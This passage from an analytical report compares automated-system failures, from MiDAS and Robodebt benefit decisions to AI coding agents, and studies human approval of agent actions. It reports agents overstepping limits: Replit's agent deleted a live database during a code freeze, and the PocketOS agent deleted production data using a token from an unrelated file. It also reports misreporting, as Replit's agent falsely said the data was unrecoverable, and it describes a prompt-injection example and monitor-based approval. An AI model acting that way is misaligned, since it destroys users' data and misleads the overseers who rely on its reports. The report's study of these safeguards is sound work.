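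This is much better evidence than a raw count of incidents or Tesla's comparison of crash rates, which counts only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. But the study is observational, and its human rate is an estimate. The adjustments may also miss differences in passengers, weather and time of day. Small errors of that kind are very unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference, so it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars injured far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers did on the streets it served.

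The comparison can't show that every behaviour is safe. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count. The study also compared driving on surface streets, so its results don't apply to freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public in November 2025. An average over past software versions also can't establish that the next update is safe.

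### When a software fix is enough

The strongest argument against suspending a fleet is that its passengers will still travel, many of them with human drivers. If Waymo's safety advantage is even half as large as the study suggests, taking all its cars off the road because of one narrow fault could cause more injuries than it prevents. This argument supports keeping the service running, but not in the conditions where the cars are known to fail, because a company can withdraw from those and keep most of the benefit.

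A software fix can be enough by itself when the fault causes little harm and later data show that it has gone away. Tesla's problem with cars braking for no reason seems to be an example. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports fell from about 300 when NHTSA opened its investigation to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost, a Chinese news site. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not mean there was no defect.

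When a fault could kill someone, the company should restrict the service first and test the fix before lifting the restriction. Suspending the whole service makes sense if nobody can define the conditions in which the fault occurs, or if the company refuses to restrict itself and the regulator cannot impose a narrower limit. By those standards, Waymo's freeway response was adequate. Its school bus response was too weak once incidents were reported after the update, but banning its cars near schools at certain hours would have been more proportionate than suspending the fleet.

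A broader suspension is justified when a company withholds information, even if an update could fix the fault, because narrower measures rely on the company's account of what happened. Waymo behaved differently from Cruise on 23 January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. It told NHTSA that day and reported that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo continued to operate.

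But companies can report collisions promptly without disclosing every problem. Regulators learned of the school bus problem from the media and from school officials, who had their own evidence. In July 2026, California added police as another independent source. Officers can now issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

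## Why were automated benefit decisions stopped so late?

A wrong decision about welfare benefits has few witnesses. It reaches one person in a letter or an email, and that person may not know that thousands of others received the same message. By contrast, police and school officials can see and report a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS made wrong decisions about unemployment benefits for 22 months, from October 2013 to August 2015. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients for more than four years, from July 2015 to November 2019.

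### How MiDAS found fraud

In 2011 Michigan passed a law that cut unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. To commit fraud under state law, a claimant had to mislead the Unemployment Insurance Agency on purpose. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, so it applied fixed rules. A federal court hearing a claimants' lawsuit set out the process in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*:

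1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported for each quarter with the benefits people had received. If an employer gave no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages equally among the 13 weeks.
2. If wages and benefits seemed to overlap, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account. It looked back six years, so many of these people had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their accounts.
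3. Claimants had to say whether they had lied on purpose and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS found fraud if someone denied lying but ticked "I needed the money".
4. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. MiDAS treated silence as fraud.
5. The agency demanded the overpayment back, with a penalty of twice that sum, or four times if it was $500 or more. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

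One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer her questionnaire. The agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She had chosen to get notices by email, and the emails only told claimants to check their accounts, without mentioning fraud. But someone had opened her account 22 times in the year before the finding, and she testified that she may have had some notice. People ignore official messages for many reasons, so failing to answer one is poor evidence of intent.

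### How much people decided

Staff took part in many cases, but they used the same decision rules as the software, and it is unclear how often they were involved. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. The system's records labelled those findings "batch", meaning automatic, and showed several steps completed within seconds, late in the evening. The agency estimated that MiDAS might have decided only about 15% of cases automatically, but its final review put the computer's share at 64%. The two figures may rest on different definitions.

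The agency's consultant, CSG, had recommended that examiners review each decision the software proposed, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. Even under that plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it. CSG also wanted to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. That hesitation had protected claimants, and as Shajari noted, such human restraint does not carry over to software.

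### What the reviews found

Michigan's first review rejected 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The state's Auditor General examined 60 of the 60,324 findings that the state's unemployment agency issued up to March 2015. This audit checked procedures and did not produce an error rate. In 46 of the 60 cases, the claimant had not replied and the agency could have tried harder to make contact, according to audit extracts in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016). Those 46 findings involved 22 people, who faced penalties totaling $184,795 and averaging about $8,400 each.

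The final review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 decided by computer and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but the penalties of up to four times that amount had no basis. The 70% and 93% figures therefore don't measure the share of people who owed nothing.

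### Averaging a year's income

Robodebt also spread income evenly, but over longer periods. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. The Royal Commission's expert explained in The Conversation that this assumed people earned steadily all year. Many did not, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first six months of a tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other six. She truthfully reports no earnings while claiming. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights:

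$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = \text{A\$}1{,}000 \text{ per fortnight.}$$

She now appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The apparent overpayment over her 13 fortnights on benefits is

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = \text{A\$}5{,}525.$$

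Her real debt is zero. Averaging would have given the right answer for someone with a steady wage, so a test on people in regular jobs could have missed the problem.

Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between the two sets of records as a reason to investigate, often by asking employers for pay details. The scheme cut back this checking and left people to find the evidence themselves. Some needed years-old payslips because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). If they could not produce them, the scheme could rely on the averaged figure.

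The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 parliamentary report. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

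### Why appeals didn't stop the decisions

Michigan's judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed or changed the rest, or sent them back to the agency. By April 2015, more than 26,000 benefit appeals of all kinds were waiting for a hearing.

However, few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal, about 7.3% of the total once the 62,784 unappealed cases are included. If judges declined to uphold 92% of those, the share of all findings that failed on appeal was only

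$$0.073 \times 0.92 \approx 6.7\%.$$

A manager who used this figure as the error rate would have thought MiDAS was ten times as accurate as the final review found. The 92% failure rate among appealed findings was a better guide, but such a rate can mislead too, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21% of appeals that did not involve fraud, so the agency may have been used to losing. Rechecking a sample of unappealed findings would have shown how accurate MiDAS was, but the agency did not start reviewing them until after it had turned off automatic fraud decisions.

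Appealing was difficult. Many people learned of a finding only after the 30 days to appeal had passed, because the agency kept using addresses from which its mail had been returned. One woman received ten overpayment notices and ten fraud notices about a single issue and had to contest each one separately. Gerdes reproduces a May 2015 memo to the US Department of Labor in which Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, two University of Michigan academics, described her case.

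Australian tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose a case and still use the same method on the next person. The appeal systems in both places corrected individual decisions, but nobody was required to stop the automated process when too many of its decisions failed.

### Warnings from officials and outsiders

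Using data the US Department of Labor already held, Shaefer and Gray found that decisions by Michigan's unemployment agency on issues other than why a job had ended rose from about 163,000 in 2013 to 423,000 in 2014, while claims fell by 9%. The increase could have had an innocent cause, such as a new computer system clearing old cases, but it was large enough to justify checking some of the decisions.

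Some of the agency's staff also objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision rules for fraud but that his advice went "unheeded". The court could not establish which director had received his advice, according to its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Administrative judges were among the first to warn of problems. Agency managers complained about them to a senior official, who pressured the most critical judges, according to *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, a Detroit Free Press story.

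The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Claimants had also sued by then, so it is hard to say which warning mattered most. She did not accept that the practice was illegal, and in September she told the Department of Labor that her staff had found no rule against it. In November, the department formally ruled that the practice broke federal law.

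In Australia, government lawyers warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation. An outside law firm reached a similar view in draft advice in 2018, but officials never had the firm finalise it. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government continued the practice until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income and conceded in court that one such debt was invalid. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

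The Royal Commission later called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the Commission's report also severely criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, one of the bodies that could have challenged the scheme earlier. Several oversight inquiries took place while the scheme was running. An inquiry that ends without stopping a scheme can help it survive, because officials can cite the inquiry in response to later complaints.

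### When mistakes bring in money

Knight Capital had a financial reason to stop its faulty trades because they were losing it money, whereas a government that wrongly demands a debt gains money if the person pays. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Australia's government had budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings from Robodebt before the scheme began, so suspending it would have left a gap that ministers had to explain.

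The agencies' financial results gave no warning that debts were false. A person who paid because she was frightened, or because she could not find a payslip from five years earlier, looked the same in the accounts as one who owed the money, so collecting more false debts made the programmes appear to work better. This does not show that officials knew the debts were false and kept them for the money.

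### Why human review wasn't enough

Robodebt's software did what officials wanted. It could divide annual income correctly and still produce an unlawful debt because the rule itself was wrong, so testing the software against its specification would not have found the problem.

MiDAS had a wrong rule too, along with faults in execution. A major fault in importing data meant that it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Better software or a careful examiner who noticed the missing information could fix that. Neither could fix the averaging rule, because an examiner who applied it would get the same answer as the computer.

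By May 2017, reviewers had checked 14,454 fraud determinations in which staff had taken part and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, about 4,950 cases and a third of all those checked, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a method the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Had those decisions stood, the reversal rate would have been about 13%.

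The final review still reversed a smaller share of investigators' findings (44%) than of the computer's (85%). Some of the gap may come from the kinds of cases each handled. Most of the fraud findings that the Department of Labor examined were automatic and based on an unreturned questionnaire, and Michigan's reviewers later overturned every finding based on a failure to respond.

Changing how missing information was handled helped most. When an employer gave no weekly wages, MiDAS had used an average that counted against the claimant. The reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer supplied the weekly figures. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings only on computer-identified discrepancies. But even after decisions returned to staff, a critic quoted by Metro Times said that many of the same abusive standards remained, with people now applying them.

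### Debts that outlasted the rollback

Turning off MiDAS's automatic fraud decisions did not cancel the findings it had already made. The agency kept collecting from Mendyk's tax refunds and wages for almost a year, until July 2016, and took $5,983.71 in all. Mendyk said she had misreported her wages by mistake, although she admitted fraud in a 2017 settlement. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, a spokesman said state law prevented the agency from reopening cases more than a year old.

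In a February 2017 court settlement, the agency agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the old findings. It finished the review that August, two years after the rollback, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 legislators set aside another $20 million to settle a separate class action, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

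## What has happened when AI agents were given wide permissions?

Michigan's MiDAS system made wrong fraud findings for 22 months before the state turned off its automatic decisions. The best-known failures of AI agents were discovered within hours because the agents had deleted data that a business was using. Most first-hand accounts of these failures come from the customer who lost the data or the company whose service deleted it, and both had reasons to blame someone else.

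### Replit and the unenforced freeze

Replit's customers describe the software they want, and an AI agent writes and runs it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app for SaaStr, the business-software community he founded. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

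Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Nothing enforced the freeze, and SaaStr says Replit's design made enforcement impossible. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, so the access the agent used for everyday work also let it delete live records. SaaStr admits it never suspected that the database was shared.

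The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). The Stack, a technology news site, dismissed the affair as largely a social media storm that arose because Lemkin believed the agent. That is harsh, since the agent did delete a live database during a freeze, but the lasting harm was small. Lemkin later told Fortune that he now knew to challenge claims like the agent's.

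The agent also produced an explanation of its behaviour, which included the claim that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. News stories repeated this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it is true, and this one had just been wrong about the recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within three days. The most important change gave each app separate development and live databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. Unlike Lemkin's warnings, this is a hard limit. Developers now move changes to the live database manually, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, though Replit planned to let the agent help with this step later.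 Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS and the token in another file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next.

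The agent ran into a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and so were the backups that PocketOS could see, because Railway kept them with the volume.

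PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he had no idea that it could also delete data, and that Railway offered no token with narrower permissions. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one project, but admits that the token creation process did not make this obvious. A narrower token might not have helped. The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, points out that even Railway's narrowest token could do anything within one environment, so a token that could change live domains could also delete live data.

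In Shajari's terms, the agent had access but no justified authority, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its instructions included a rule against destructive commands, but the rule, as the agent quoted it afterward, was about commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. Crane treats the deletion as a clear violation, but it may be closer to a gap in the rule, which is another reason not to depend on written rules alone.

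The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data, but it later recovered all of it.

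Railway still lets agents delete volumes, but the owner now has 48 hours to notice and undo the deletion. Customers who deleted volumes through Railway's website already had this window, and Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it had extended it to commands sent by software. The change applies equally to people, scripts and agents. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

### Amazon's disputed outages

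Amazon disputes much of the press reporting about its own agents. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four employees, that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage the previous December. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal for 80% of staff to use Kiro each week. In a later article, The Stack repeated the claim that Kiro had wiped a live environment and recreated it.

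Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

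Amazon is probably right that a person or another tool could have caused the same outage with that role. But when an agent works under an engineer's permissions, an access control mistake that makes those permissions too broad also gives the agent too much authority. Amazon did not describe what Kiro did, so it is unclear whether a person would have taken the same step. The company added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

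In March, Amazon's shopping site failed for some users, more than 22,000 of whom reported problems. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on a mandatory meeting about a "trend of incidents", some of which involved AI-assisted changes. Other reports said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

Amazon said the reports of new approval requirements were false. It said the meeting was a routine weekly one, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was an error of commission in Kahn and colleagues' sense, and narrower permissions for the tool would not have prevented it, because the engineer took the action.

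Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates the two statements to about 20 February and 11 March and reads them as defensive. Amazon knows the causes better than outsiders do, but it also sells Kiro. Amazon has confirmed only one restriction, peer review for access to live systems, which applies whether a person or an AI wrote the change. The press has also reported that AI-assisted work needs senior sign-off, but Amazon denies this.

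### What the VentureBeat surveys can support

Known incidents are a poor guide to how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker's involvement, but Cyera sells security products, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Surveys can at least show what companies are doing about the risk.

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked people who work on AI at companies whether their organisations already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share who said yes to either fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

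The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% did not deploy agents, which leaves about 118. The July survey had 108 in all, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). If these had been random samples, the margin of error on the fall of 19 percentage points would have been about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{108} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{118}} \approx 0.12,$$

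or 12 points. (It would be slightly wider without the July respondents who had no agents.) A fall of 19 points would then be hard to put down to chance.

But the samples were not random. Each was a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to respond, so the formula leaves out what may be the largest source of error. The August group had more people with the final say on buying AI, 53% against 44%, but this does not explain the fall. In both months these buyers were more willing than respondents overall to drop human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among buyers at organisations with agents, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

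The 75% and 56% also combine authority that companies have already given with authority they plan to give. An earlier VentureBeat survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), found that 34% of 157 organisations already allowed such changes for low-risk agents and 33% were preparing to. In August the matching figures for all 140 respondents were 27% and 20%. With samples this small, the seven-point fall in companies allowing the changes could easily be chance, though the 13-point fall in those preparing to is less likely to be. The surveys are therefore better evidence that companies shelved plans than that they rolled back authority already given.

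Plumb says the data do not establish why. Bad experience is an obvious candidate, since 61% of August respondents at organisations that test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then fail customers in the past year. However, Renascence reports that in July the companies with such failures were moving faster than others toward removing human review. Perhaps they simply used more agents, and so had both more failures and more reason to automate. (Some agents can also recognise a test, which gives companies another reason to distrust a pass.)

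In a larger survey on a broader question, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said that their AI can act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). This shows that the concern extends beyond VentureBeat's readers, but it doesn't show whether the concern grew over the summer.

### What agents have in common with older automation

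The three companies' accounts all describe a mistaken belief about what the software could do. SaaStr thought that its test and live databases were separate. PocketOS thought its token was for web domains. Amazon's engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it relied on a $2 million limit that it had never connected to the software sending orders. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 21% of organisations surveyed could not stop a runaway agent's spending in real time.

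People also trusted agents too much. Lemkin believed the agent's statement that the data was gone, much as the Patriot crew believed the label on the screen. Crane's agent had access to an over-broad token, and using a more capable model did not narrow the token's permissions. He had reason to think he was being careful, since he had chosen what he calls the most capable model on the market and given it explicit safety rules.

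Speed also matters, but agents and trading programs need different protection. An automatic halt in the first minute would have prevented most of Knight's loss. PocketOS lost its data to a single command, so a halt triggered by the damage would have come too late, and a limit on the number of commands would have allowed the first one. Only checking the command beforehand or delaying its execution could have helped, and Railway chose the delay.

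Abdelwahab argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Knight's engineers are a counterexample, because they spread the fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it. Abdelwahab also works for the company that carried out the deletion, so he has an interest in presenting the agent as the unusual part of the incident.

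### Where the comparison breaks down

MCAS could only move the stabiliser, so Boeing could have tested it at every speed and with every sensor failure. An agent with an account-wide token can use every command the service offers, in any order, for any task someone describes to it. Nobody can test all those combinations, and an agent's good record on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on the next. A short list of permitted commands is therefore more dependable than a long list of forbidden ones. PocketOS's rule against git commands shows how easily a prohibition can miss something.

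Agents also change more often. In an October 2026 VentureBeat survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 45% of those companies either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. The survey covered AI systems in general, so the share for agents may differ.

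Boeing kept its old safety rating for MCAS after making the function four times as powerful. A company does something similar when it replaces an agent's model but keeps the agent's permissions, and it may do this every few months. Other parts of the agent can change too. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that the biggest differences in results come from the harness, the code that gives a model its instructions and controls which tools it can use. Box therefore tests models and harnesses together.

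Copies of one model share its faults. This distinguishes agents from human staff more than from older automation, since every 737 MAX had the same MCAS. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of taking a harmful action on any given day. If their failures are independent, about one agent fails each day. If they all fail on the same rare input, and it reaches them all at once, no agent fails on 999 days out of 1,000 and all of them fail on the remaining day. The average is the same, but the second group shows no failures until every agent fails at once, and limiting each agent does little to limit the total harm. Many unrelated products can also run on the same model, a newer development that means companies that have never dealt with each other may share a fault.

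An agent can also take instructions from text it reads as part of its work. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in that text. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction in white type for AI systems to pay a different bank account. An ordinary payment program would extract the amount and ignore the instruction, but an agent might obey it. False data could also mislead older systems, but no sensor reading could have given MCAS a new task. Text can also mislead an AI system when there is no attacker, as Amazon's outdated wiki did.

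The most important difference between PocketOS and Knight was that the PocketOS agent could find a route nobody had planned. Knight's Power Peg function could send far too many orders, but it could not search the company's files for a password to another system, as an agent can. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) relays a researcher's finding that a group of agents had hacked into a government agency and other organisations.

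An organisation therefore has to place its limits where the action takes effect, because an agent may bypass a limit on the expected route. Railway's 48-hour delay existed before April, but only on the website, which the agent did not use. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the service limits only agents that use it. The PocketOS agent found its token on a disk, and a similar agent could do the same and ignore the service. The delay on every deletion protects better because it applies whichever route an agent takes.

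### How easily software work can be undone

The case for giving software agents wide authority is that people can usually reverse the agents' mistakes. SaaStr and PocketOS both eventually got their data back, whereas nobody could reverse the Patriot shootdowns or the MAX crashes. Developers keep every earlier version of their code and can test a change on a copy first. Railway's approach, to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", suits software because most things in the field are recoverable.

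This is a good argument for giving software agents broader permissions than missile batteries. But work is reversible only if someone has set up a way to reverse it and knows it exists. Lemkin nearly gave up on his data because the agent told him it couldn't be recovered. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, another agent, which had access to a television production's server, reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release, and the show could not air.

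Restoring data also leaves some consequences in place. Railway recovered PocketOS's records, but PocketOS's customers had already spent a Saturday morning without them. After the first restoration, from the old backup, customers who had joined in the previous three months were missing from the database but still in the payment system, which kept billing them. The Stack argues that companies need tools to undo an agent's specific actions, because restoring a whole backup can mean a lot of downtime. It can also discard legitimate work done since the backup. Some agent actions, such as sending an email or exposing a password, have effects outside any system the company can restore.

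### What it costs to delegate too little

Restrictions have drawbacks too, but they are harder to see because people rarely publish accounts of work an agent was not allowed to do. When the Air Force restricted the Army's Patriot batteries in 2003, for example, it risked letting a missile through. For most software agents, restrictions cause delays and take up people's time. In VentureBeat's August survey, 30% of respondents expected human review to be the area of reliability spending that would grow most, narrowly ahead of monitoring tools.

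Suppose that an agent makes 300 small changes a day and a careful review of each takes five minutes. The reviews take 25 hours a day, which is more than three people's full-time work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. If a review takes time $c$, a change is harmful with probability $p$, and the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the harmful ones, then review pays for itself when the average harm $H$, measured in hours of work, satisfies

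$$H > \frac{c}{p\,r}.$$

If one change in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches all of them, the threshold is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. Reviewing every change is then well worth the time if a typical mistake destroys a database, but not if it takes an hour to undo. A company can therefore save most of the reviewers' time by making mistakes easy to reverse and having people review only the changes that remain irreversible. Railway's delay barely inconveniences its customers, since few of them need deleted data to disappear immediately.

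Awkward controls can also lead people to grant more authority than they intended. According to Railway, the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. A developer who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions may similarly hand the approvals to software, as Claude Code's automatic approval allows, or stop reading them. Approving actions without reading them lowers $r$. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful changes, the threshold doubles to about 167 hours, and the company still suffers the harm from the other half.

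## Does human approval of each action keep an agent safe?

Reviewing an agent's actions protects a company only if the reviewer catches most of the harmful ones. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people approving a coding agent's commands caught about one dangerous command in seven. People did better in two other 2026 experiments, but they still caught only about 60% of the problems in one and 40% in the other.

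### Monitoring automation in the laboratory

Researchers studied how people monitor machines long before AI agents existed. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work or took over a later stage of it. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

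Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. In the 16 experiments that measured routine performance, results improved as automation increased (an average of +0.51). In the nine that measured what happened when the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves, people did worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34). Both patterns were stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose the action (+0.68 and −0.90). Not all six measured recovery, though, so the −0.90 is based on very few results.

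These correlations show how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people became. Most of the experiments used students, and none let participants practise with a failure beforehand. The Patriot crews had similarly not practised recognising false alarms. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

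An agent that asks for permission has already chosen its action, and people recovered worst under that arrangement. But approving an action differs from taking over a broken machine. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer test, in which 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the tests provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

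Programming skill helped people fix the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

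A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is discouraging for anyone supervising an agent that is usually right.

### The Claude Code study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with "auto mode" for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions that could do real damage and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Claude then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

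Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study behind the change. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

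Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers rejected only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

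Testers also did worse later in a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

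Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. On its own, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read those. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

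### Average users and careful reviewers

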